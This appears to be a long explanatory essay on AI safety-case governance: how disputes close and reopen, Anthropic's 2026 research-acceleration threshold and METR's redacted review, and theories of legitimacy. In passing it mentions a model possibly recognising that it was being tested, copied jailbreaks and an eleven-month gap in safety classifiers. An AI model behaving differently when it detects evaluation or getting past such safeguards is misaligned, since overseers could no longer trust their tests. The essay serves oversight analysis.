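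These arguments are much stronger against a full hearing than against a short reply. The Commission can tell an academic that it compared her figures with the developer's records and found no breach, without showing her the records. It can also answer copied complaints together and screen out most weak complaints with something like the contention test.

The Commission already follows a similar procedure in competition law. A person or company with a legitimate interest can file a formal complaint about a cartel or an abuse of market power. The Commission does not have to investigate every complaint, and can reject one because other cases matter more. But under Regulation 773/2004 it must tell the complainant its reasons and consider their response. If they still disagree, it issues a decision that they can challenge in court. A similar rule for AI models would let the Commission set its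 own priorities and protect confidential information, while requiring it to tell downstream providers why it rejected their complaints. Academics and citizens would benefit only if the EU also let them complain.

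## How a dispute closes and when it reopens

Closure is the end of a dispute, by whatever means, after which the parties act on a settled answer. A company whose complaint the European Commission rejects may still think the Commission is wrong, and new evidence may prove the company right a month later. People who rely on a safety case therefore need to know how the disputes about it ended and what would reopen them.

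### Six ways to end a dispute

In 1987 the philosophers H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan published *Scientific Controversies*, a collection of studies of disputes over subjects such as continental drift, nuclear power and the supposed cancer drug laetrile. They describe five ways such a dispute can end: sound argument, consensus, negotiation, force and loss of interest. Tom Beauchamp, one of the contributors, includes procedure in a similar list, as when a court gives judgment. A dispute over a safety case ends by procedure when somebody with the authority to decide it does so.

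| How the dispute ends | Safety example | Can others rely on the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | An evaluator suspects that the developer tested the wrong model, but digital fingerprints in the logs match the released version | Yes, since anyone with the logs can check |
| Consensus | Every specialist on a panel comes to believe that the filters work | Only if they examined good evidence |
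| Negotiation | An evaluator wants 1,000 simulated attacks, the developer offers 200, and they settle on 500 | As a plan for testing, but not as proof that 500 is enough |
| Force | A developer cuts off an evaluator who keeps objecting | No |
| Loss of interest | Critics stop discussing a model's flaws when its successor comes out | No |
| Authorised decision | A nuclear regulator lets an operator restart a reactor | For deciding what the operator may do, and beyond that only as far as the regulator examined the case well |

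Consensus is easy to mistake for sound argument. Ten specialists may agree because each checked the logs, or because each assumed the others had.

An authority's decision can justify acting on a claim without justifying belief in it. When Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) let EDF restart a reactor at Hunterston in 2020, an EDF engineer with doubts about the cracked core could reasonably go along with the decision, but a local council planning for accidents should not have treated it as proof that the core was sound. The decision settled whether EDF could run the reactor, but the council still had to decide how to prepare for an accident.

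The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case may have ended because people lost interest. The case had expired before the review came out, and DeepMind had no duty to respond. But the objection still matters just as much if newer Gemini models share a flaw that the reviewers found.

### Finality and revision

Hospitals and software companies that rely on an accepted model cannot sign a year's contract if the developer may lose its permission in any month. Reopening a settled dispute can also be unfair. A developer that met the agreed standard in March can reasonably complain if a reviewer applies a stricter one in June to the same model and evidence. Without some limit on reopening disputes, the side with more money or patience could also win by repeating itself.

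Courts generally stop a losing party from bringing the same claim again. In American nuclear licensing, a party that wants to reopen a hearing record after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has closed it must normally act promptly, raise a significant safety or environmental issue, and show that the new evidence would probably have changed the result. Under its "backfit" rule, the NRC can generally order changes to a licensed plant only if they would make people substantially safer and are worth their cost. Changes that a plant needs to be adequately safe are exempt from this test.

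Closing a dispute for good makes less sense for an AI model than for a reactor, because the model's surroundings change quickly. The developer may add a web browser, a longer memory or a team of other agents without retraining the model. Attackers also learn, and once one publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people can copy it.

Sometimes the first decision was wrong from the start. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". It deserves credit for correcting itself, but people who had relied on the earlier rating were depending on a flawed safeguard.

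The argument for finality is strongest when someone repeats an old objection with nothing new to support it, and weakest when the system has changed or someone has evidence that the first reviewers lacked. Prakken's game makes no allowance for new evidence or changes to the system, because nobody can move after the final decision. Such a procedure would suit a dispute over a small sum, such as 500 euros, better than a dispute over the safety of a frontier model.

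### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had written a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

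In *The Nimrod Review*, his 2009 investigation for the government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ endorsed that work without reading BAE's reports. Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years.

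An authorised decision had formally closed the question, but the people who made it were relying on a consensus that nobody had tested. A careful reader could have found the unresolved hazards in the records, but the first thorough outside examination came after the accident.

The ministry had also received a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call, but the ministry did not reconsider the fire risk as a whole. A rule that any duct failure reopens the fire section of the safety case would have forced someone to review it. The same people might still have repeated the same poor analysis, so a reopened case needs at least one reviewer who did not approve the original.

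### Expiry dates, triggers and periodic reviews

Nuclear operators in Britain must review their safety cases periodically as a condition of their licences, even if no accident or complaint has prompted a review. They usually carry out a full review every ten years. The operator compares the plant with modern standards, checks how its equipment has aged and considers what has gone wrong at other plants. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the results and can press for improvements. Everyone knows the date years ahead, so the operator can plan around the review.

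Between these reviews, operators monitor indicators with limits set in advance. At Hunterston, the safety case in force in 2018 allowed up to 350 cracks in the reactor's graphite core. EDF later estimated that there were about 370, so it had to make a new case even if it believed the reactor was safe. ONR eventually gave permission for only about six months of operation.

Frontier AI already has some of these devices. DeepMind's scheming case had an expiry date, the EU's code of practice makes signatories state trigger conditions, and Anthropic's regular risk reports are a kind of periodic review. The Commission can also reopen a case it has settled if the company breaks a promise.

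For the invented biology model from earlier, a regulator could combine all four devices:

- The acceptance expires after six months.
- It lapses sooner if the developer gives the model laboratory equipment to control.
- The developer measures every week how many dangerous requests get past the filters, and the case reopens if the figure exceeds 1 in 100.
- Every third month, an outside reviewer checks whether the original argument still describes the product.

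The expiry date is needed because nobody can list every change that might make the model dangerous. Six months is a long time to leave broken filters in place, so the triggers are needed as well. A developer has an obvious reason not to look very hard for the 1-in-100 figure, so the regulator should be able to repeat the measurement.

Whoever writes such a rule must also decide whether the model stays in use during the review. Hunterston's reactor stayed off during its review. But switching off a model that hospitals depend on could itself cause harm, and if shutdown were automatic, a competitor could trigger it by filing a weak report. A sensible compromise is to restrict only the use under review, for example by withdrawing the model's help with pathogens while leaving the rest of it running.

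### When a new report justifies a review

Suppose a regulator has accepted a claim that has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. Then a report arrives that is ten times likelier to appear if the claim is wrong than if it is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of error by ten:

*New odds = (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × 10 ≈ 0.204*

*New chance of error = 0.204 ÷ 1.204 ≈ 17 per cent*

The claim is still probably right. But suppose a review counts as a loss of 1 unit and an uncorrected error as a loss of 20. Before the report, the expected loss from leaving the claim alone was 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, less than the loss from a review. After the report, it is 0.17 × 20, or about 3.4, so the regulator should review the claim.

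With these costs, a review is worthwhile once the chance of error passes 5 per cent (1 ÷ 20). To justify a review, a report therefore needs to be only about 2.6 times as likely if the claim is wrong as if it is right. A challenger who had to show that the claim was probably false would need far stronger evidence.

The calculation assumes that a review always finds an error if there is one, never reports one that isn't there, and finishes in time to prevent the whole loss. It also assumes that the regulator's estimates are sound, that the report contains evidence the first reviewers did not have, and that the regulator counts everyone's losses. Few of these assumptions will be exactly true, but some matter more than others.

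An imperfect review may be good enough. One that caught only 30 per cent of errors would save about 0.3 × 3.4, or just over 1 unit, so it would barely be worth doing. If a review that catches 80 per cent of errors finds none, the chance of error falls from 17 to about 4 per cent, which is below the threshold but still twice what it was at the start. The regulator can close the claim again, though it should need less new evidence to reopen it next time.

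Weak reports can together justify a review. A report that is only twice as likely to appear if the claim is wrong as if it is right raises the chance of error to 3.9 per cent and the expected loss to 0.8, which is too low to justify a review. Two such reports from independent sources raise them to 7.5 per cent and 1.5, which is enough. The regulator should therefore keep a record of challenges that fell short. If two people repeat the same blog post, their challenges count as one report.

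The assumption about whose losses count matters most in deciding who may reopen a case. If the developer would bear only 5 of the 20 units of loss, its own expected loss after the first report is about 0.85 units, so it would rationally skip a review that is well worth having when everyone's losses are counted.

Catastrophic risks also change the answer. If an uncorrected error caused a loss of 1,000 units, the original 2 per cent chance would mean an expected loss of 20 units, and the regulator should order another review without waiting for a complaint.

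### Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic changed its answer on whether AI had made its models improve twice as fast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company meets its safety policy's threshold for automated research if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. Such a doubling means that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate.

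For this second route, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not count as doubling the pace of progress. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a long training run.

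Anthropic lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to its policy since its previous Risk Report in February, so people comparing that report with the new one could not assume that both applied the same test.

#### Two versions of the August report

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI has sped up its research. In public, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

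The public sentence, which put the factor at "less than two", matched the central estimate but omitted the uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to prepare for faster AI development needed to know that Anthropic could not be sure the factor was below two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

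#### METR's two documents

METR published both of its documents on November 5. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

The other document covers Anthropic's progress up to October. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.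 METR subjectively estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the increase.

The uncertainty was too wide for a more careful measurement of 1.97 to settle the dispute. Other evidence might have helped, but Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

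Readers of the same documents also disagreed about the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was not one of the investigators, compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra and suggests that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the full report.

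#### The answer in a share prospectus

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it admitted that this had happened before, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

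On November 10 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the system card was about a single model, while the later statement was about where the company's research is heading.

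Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company did not name the future models, estimate the acceleration it expected from them or give a date. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the new answer.

Counting expectations is still a good rule, because benchmark scores measure research that has already happened, and a company that waits for them will take precautions too late. But the rule works better with an earlier trigger for outside review. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. If an estimate of 1.5 had been enough to trigger a review, one would have been due by then at the latest, and reviewers could have examined the forecasts before the company made its decision.

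Anthropic continued its research after meeting the threshold. Under its policy, it plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems, and assess its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. On November 10, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

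#### Parliament asks for the evidence

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic on November 27 for METR's unredacted assessment. He gave the company until December 4 to supply it or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

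The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne's argument is good, because Anthropic's reason for keeping the evidence from competitors does not apply in the same way to a committee that promises not to publish it. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that MPs may struggle to interpret raw training data. Letting a few specialists read the document on the committee's behalf would largely address these concerns.

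Byrne has so far only asked for documents. Commons committees can formally order people to produce them, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666 and has little power over documents held in California.

#### Who closed the question, and for whom?

| Party | Is it settled that Anthropic has met the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes. Its own policy lets it decide, and the decision activates its own plans |
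| Investors | They have a formal answer, and can sue over materially false statements in the prospectus |
| METR | It gave its best estimate of the pace, but has no power to decide |
| The Commons committee | No. It wants to see the evidence first |
| The public | They have Anthropic's answer, without most of the evidence |

Anthropic closed the question for itself by an authorised decision. One reason to believe its answer is that METR had independently found a similar pace. Another is that a company has little reason to announce falsely that it has reached one of its own danger thresholds, although rapid progress does appeal to investors. If Anthropic had decided in November that it had not met the threshold, neither METR nor the committee could have overruled it.

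Nobody has settled whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. The question lost most of its practical importance after November 10, and people may stop discussing it. It still matters for judging the next Risk Report, because the answer would help readers decide how uncertain a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2" may be.

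## What makes acceptance legitimate: fair procedure or reliable judgement

A decision is legitimate if people who think it is wrong still have good reason to go along with it. Suppose a regulator approves a model over the objections of one of its own engineers. If the approval is legitimate, the engineer may appeal or publish a dissent, but should not sabotage the launch.

Legitimacy is different from trust. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Fabienne Peter's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts two senses of legitimacy. For the sociologist Max Weber, an authority was legitimate if its subjects believed in it. Most philosophers ask instead whether it actually has the right to decide. The public might trust a reviewer who never opens the test logs more than one who reads every line. A survey can measure that trust but cannot show which reviewer deserves it.

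A decision has procedural legitimacy if its authority comes from a fair process, such as one that hears everyone affected. It has epistemic legitimacy if its authority comes from a method that tends to reach correct answers. If a panel hears everyone affected but misreads the evidence, its decision has at most procedural legitimacy.

Philosophers developed these ideas mainly for states, which can force people to obey. An AI company can expose people to a risk they cannot refuse, so it owes them a justification for similar reasons, even though it cannot jail them.

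### Cakes, trials and lotteries

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in a reference book on Rawls, gives his examples:

| Kind | Is there a right result independent of the procedure? | Does the procedure guarantee it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | One person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece |
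| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | Any result of a fair procedure is fair | A lottery |

Safety decisions mostly resemble trials. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen does not depend on who reviewed it, and any review could get the answer wrong. Some related decisions are more like lotteries. If 200 hospitals have equally good claims to early access and the developer can support only 20, drawing lots would be fair. Setting the acceptable level of risk falls between the two. No measurement can show that a limit of one in ten million is right and one in five million is wrong, but a limit of one in ten would be indefensible.

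Pure procedural justice does not work for safety reviews, because a perfectly conducted review does not make a dangerous model safe. This holds even if Morss is right to argue, against Rawls, that pure procedural justice best represents what people want from criminal trials.

### Is a fair procedure enough?

Some philosophers, called pure proceduralists, think that a fair procedure is all that legitimacy requires. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

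1. People disagree deeply about which decisions are good and share no standard for settling the matter.
2. A decision therefore cannot bind the losers by being good, because they deny that it is.
3. The losers can still recognise that a procedure gave everyone an equal part in the decision.
4. So a decision is binding if it comes from a fair procedure, whatever the decision is.

The philosopher David Estlund objects in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) that tossing a coin is also fair, since everyone equally has no chance to influence the result. A coin toss is also much cheaper than an election. Yet hardly anyone would let a coin choose a government, because, Estlund argues, people expect voters to judge at least somewhat better than chance.

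Proceduralists can reply that democracy is fair in a way a coin toss is not. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, for example, argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. This may explain why a vote is better than a coin toss, but not why voters should look at the evidence. If 500 residents politely debated a proposed reactor and then voted without anyone reading the safety report, they would have treated each other as equals and still made a reckless decision.

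The first premise is also weaker for safety than for politics in general. A developer and its critics usually agree that a model should not help anyone kill thousands of people, but disagree about whether it would.

### Does expertise give authority?

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified if people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. Applied to AI safety, this gives an argument for letting experts decide:

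1. Some safety decisions are better than others.
2. Certain experts are much more reliable than other people at telling which.
3. Everyone has reason to avoid a catastrophe, and would do so more reliably by following those experts.
4. So the experts' decisions are binding.

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but he calls inferring authority from that knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. People can also reasonably doubt that a supposed expert is one. A developer's scientists probably know its model best, but an outsider has good reason to question their judgement of a product their employer wants to sell.

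Raz replied that such objections show only that expertise is not sufficient for authority, though it may still be necessary. Peter also asks whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate in an emergency, when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing to act. Somebody who fears that AI could kill everyone might use this argument to justify putting a few scientists in charge, but the evidence about losing control of AI is not yet robust.

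### Estlund's epistemic proceduralism

Estlund's own theory combines fairness to different points of view with a demand for accuracy. A legitimate procedure must meet three conditions:

- People can justify it in terms acceptable to every "qualified" point of view.
- It reaches correct decisions more often than a random choice would.
- It is the most accurate, or nearly the most accurate, of the procedures that meet the other two conditions.

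Estlund does not give a full list of qualified views, but excludes, for example, the belief that one race has a right to rule others. A view can be qualified and still be false. The view that all frontier models should be banned and the view that they should be released immediately cannot both be right, but both seem qualified. A review panel drawn entirely from either camp would therefore fail the first condition.

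Decisions made by a legitimate procedure are, within limits, binding even if they are wrong. Estlund's model is a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convicted prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake. The verdict is binding partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, are much better than chance at identifying the guilty.

Nobody asks citizens to consent to the jury system, so Estlund adds that if refusing consent to a procedure would be morally wrong, the procedure has the same authority as if people had consented. The public has not consented to any system for reviewing AI models either. Under Estlund's theory, a good enough system could bind people anyway, but a developer could not create that authority just by announcing a policy.

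Estlund's theory can favour a less accurate procedure. Suppose a company's chief scientist would judge 90 per cent of models correctly and an independent panel 80 per cent. If outsiders can reasonably doubt the scientist's neutrality, the theory favours the panel, even though it would make ten more mistakes per 100 decisions. This is a serious drawback if one mistake could kill thousands of people. The panel can reduce its mistakes by questioning the scientist as a witness, which lets it use the scientist's knowledge and still make the decision itself.

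A bigger problem for safety reviews is that "better than random" can be a very low standard. If 95 of every 100 models are safe, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. But that reviewer approves all five dangerous models. A safety review should therefore have to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones and meet a strict limit on how many dangerous ones it misses. Estlund's theory allows such a rule because it is a philosophical framework and does not specify how particular institutions should work.

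Estlund does not rely on the jury theorem, partly because voters with a shared prejudice can do worse than chance. He also does not object to panels whose majority judgements contradict each other. A patient who consults several doctors wants the best treatment, he argues, and need not care whether the doctors' majority judgements are consistent. This argument is less convincing for safety cases, because a developer whose case fails needs to know what to repair.

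### Peter's alternative

Estlund values deliberation because it tends to produce better decisions. *The Procedural Epistemic Value of Deliberation* (Peter, 2012) argues that deliberation also has epistemic value of its own, which comes from people being accountable to each other for their beliefs.

Her argument concerns "epistemic peers", people who regard each other as equally likely to make a mistake. Suppose a scientist at a developer and one at an outside evaluator are peers and have read the same logs. One concludes that the model recognised it was being tested, and the other that it did not. Neither can dismiss the other merely for disagreeing. Each has a reason to reconsider, based on the other's claim as well as the logs.

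Peter built on such ideas in a theory that counts a decision as legitimate if it comes from democratic deliberation that is fair both politically and epistemically. Legitimacy then depends partly on how many people could take part and how thoroughly they criticised the claims behind each proposal. Deciding by coin toss fails this test because no one answers objections.

Critics may ask why criticism has value if it doesn't help find the truth. *Epistemic Value of Public Deliberation in a Democratic Decision-Making Process* defends Estlund's focus on correct outcomes against three of Peter's objections. But Peter's approach has a practical advantage for AI safety. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody knows how often safety reviews reach the right answer, whereas anyone with the records can check whether reviewers answered each objection.

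In a later book, Peter argues that legitimacy depends both on respect for citizens' wills and on how decision-makers respond to evidence about what there is most reason to do. This view brings her closer to Estlund and suits safety decisions better than a theory based only on the quality of the discussion.

### Right and wrong results

A sound review can approve a dangerous model, and a poor one can approve a safe model:

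| Procedure | Result | Example | Does it bind people who disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Independent reviewers test a model's filters, answer every objection and approve a safe model | Yes |
| Sound | Wrong | The same reviewers approve a model, and attackers later invent a method nobody had foreseen | Yes, until someone reopens the case |
| Flawed | Right | A developer correctly rates a risk as low, but its argument is inadequate | No |
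| Flawed | Wrong | The Nimrod safety case left hazards unresolved, and the aircraft caught fire | No |

All four positions require more than a correct outcome for a decision to be legitimate, but they disagree about what makes a procedure flawed. Take Anthropic's February claim about automated research, which METR thought correct but poorly supported. If Anthropic had invited everyone affected to comment and given them an equal vote, somebody who cares only about fairness would have to call the result legitimate, even though the staff survey offered as evidence was weak. Estlund could reject it if the procedure routinely accepted such weak evidence, and Peter could reject it if nobody had answered the criticism of the survey. An outsider could therefore believe the conclusion because of METR's own evidence without being obliged to defer to Anthropic's next claim.

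The second row of the table is harder to accept, because it means a decision can be legitimate even if it gets people killed. The developer must still help the victims, though, and nobody has to ignore new evidence. Estlund also limits the authority of mistaken decisions. An employee with proof that an approved model is about to cause a disaster should not have to wait for an appeal.

### When the evidence is secret

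Secrecy is a problem for all of these theories. The public cannot see whether a closed hearing was fair, or check whether the experts deserve their reputation. Estlund's argument relies on the public being able to see that a procedure is accurate, and Peter's example of a disagreement between peers works best when both peers have disclosed all their evidence.

People accept some decisions based on evidence they have not seen. A patient trusts a blood test without visiting the laboratory because the method is standard and other people have measured its error rate. Research on losing control of AI has no such settled methods, so Cotra argued in September for publishing the evidence. Cotra thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

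Cotra expects publication to bring three benefits:

- Developers could copy each other's safety methods. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they learn mostly from public documents, which are often too vague.
- Scientists outside the companies could help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but gain much less than company employees from faster development.
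- Readers could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly reviewer.

Developers reply that some evidence would help criminals get past safeguards or help rivals build more powerful models. Almost any reasonable person could accept the argument about crime, because the public would bear the harm. The argument about rivals is more mixed. Sharing the information could increase the danger by speeding up every developer, but withholding it also protects a company's profits. Competition is also a poor reason to hide safety methods, since everyone benefits if competitors copy them. Cotra accepts that companies will need to redact some intellectual property, and METR did not publish the prompts it used in its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

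The developer should therefore have to justify each redaction separately, and somebody else should rule on whether the reason is good enough. Outsiders could then accept the rule for keeping secrets even if they never see the secrets. Three other measures can replace some of what secrecy removes:

| Measure | What outsiders gain | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewers read everything in confidence | Somebody without a stake in the product has checked the evidence | A way to check the reviewers' judgement |
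| The developer discloses where it made redactions and why | They know what kind of evidence is missing and whether a conclusion depends on it | The evidence itself |
| A parliamentary committee reads the evidence in private | People they can vote out have seen it | Technical expertise, unless the committee hires advisers, and any voice for people in other countries |

British courts use "special advocates", who resemble cleared reviewers, in national security cases. A special advocate may see secret evidence and argue on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it, but usually cannot discuss the case freely with that person after seeing the evidence. The advocate may then miss an innocent explanation that only that person could give. A cleared reviewer of an AI model could similarly miss a flaw that an outside researcher would recognise immediately.

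Choosing cleared reviewers from opposing camps would help. If a critic of the company and one of its supporters both read the secret evidence and agree, outsiders learn more than they would from two reviewers the company picked. A regulator could also test the reviewers by planting ten known errors in a mock safety case and publishing how many they found. This would show how reliable the reviewers are without revealing anything about a real model, although errors invented for a test may be easier to find than real ones.

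Giving METR's unredacted assessment to Liam Byrne's parliamentary committee would do little for the public by itself. The committee's members could then report whether they think the redactions were justified and whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

### Do fair procedures persuade the losers?

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued for decades that people accept authority more readily if they think it treats them fairly. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the police and courts depended more on how fairly they thought officials had treated them than on whether they had got the result they wanted. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler divides fairness into fair decision-making, which requires neutrality and a chance to speak, and fair treatment, which requires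 respect and trustworthy officials.

*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 196 results from 64 of the later studies that looked for the same pattern. But correlations between these attitudes cannot show what causes what, because people who already respect the police may both obey the law and describe the police as fair.

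Experiments can separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the result. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reported 27 such experiments from Sweden. In 18, people read about an imaginary decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, to spend on a party or give to Doctors Without Borders. The researchers varied how each decision was made, then asked people how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

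Getting the preferred result mattered about twice as much as the procedure. The gap was wider in the first experiment, in which 312 adults read that either a referendum or expert administrators had decided on religious symbols:

| Cause | Effect through perceived fairness | Direct effect | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A referendum instead of experts | 0.108 | −0.011 | 0.097 |
| Getting the preferred result | 0.074 | 0.323 | 0.397 |

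People rated the same procedure as fairer if they had won (0.074). In five of the eight experiments that compared a direct vote with a decision by experts, the choice between them had no statistically significant overall effect on acceptance. Whether experts or elected representatives decided also rarely made a difference.

Most of the participants were Swedish secondary school pupils, and none of the decisions involved a risk of death. Still, the results suggest that a better procedure for reviewing AI models would win over only some opponents. It may do even less for people who see the issue as a moral one. Esaiasson and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Linda Skitka, who found that fairness matters little to people with strong moral convictions about the outcome.

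Listening and explaining may still help. In a separate survey experiment and case study, Esaiasson found that both increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did, provided people believed that politicians had paid attention. People on the losing side found that hard to believe. A regulator could give them better grounds for believing they had been heard by publishing each main objection with its answer and any change it led to.

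Fair treatment can also make people trust a decision too easily. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* considers the idea that people treat a fair procedure as a sign that a court has found the truth. If so, a developer could gain trust by holding a polite public hearing about a badly tested model.

### Whom the public wants to decide

Several surveys have asked Americans who should control advanced AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the earliest of these, a survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. Bryson Gillette surveyed another 2,000 that autumn for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Verasight questioned 1,690 adults in June 2026 for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). In *AI Governance*, Fathom asked whom people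 trust to govern AI.

| Survey | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above" was the most common answer. Multinational and public-private partnerships led the other options |
| Bryson Gillette | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | International scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientific bodies led. AI companies came fourth |
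| Verasight | Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Fathom | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 71%, technology companies 61%, federal agencies 51% |

The answers partly depend on how the question is asked and on how much people know about AI. Companies did better than federal agencies in Fathom's survey, where people could trust both, but far worse than the government in Verasight's, where people had to choose one. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who knew least about what AI can do put technology companies first.

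Most Americans want outside checks on powerful AI systems, but fewer are sure who should run them. In Verasight's survey, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, 89 per cent wanted companies to publish safety test results, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky system. But when Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a particular model, 56 per cent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

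Confidence in the government also changes. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. This may be partly because a Republican was president. A review body that people trust only while their own party is in power would struggle to meet Estlund's first condition, so fixed terms and members chosen by both parties could help.

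Majority support in a survey cannot make a procedure legitimate, because the majority may not have considered how accurate the procedure is or whether the minority could reasonably accept it. These four surveys also cover only one country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.
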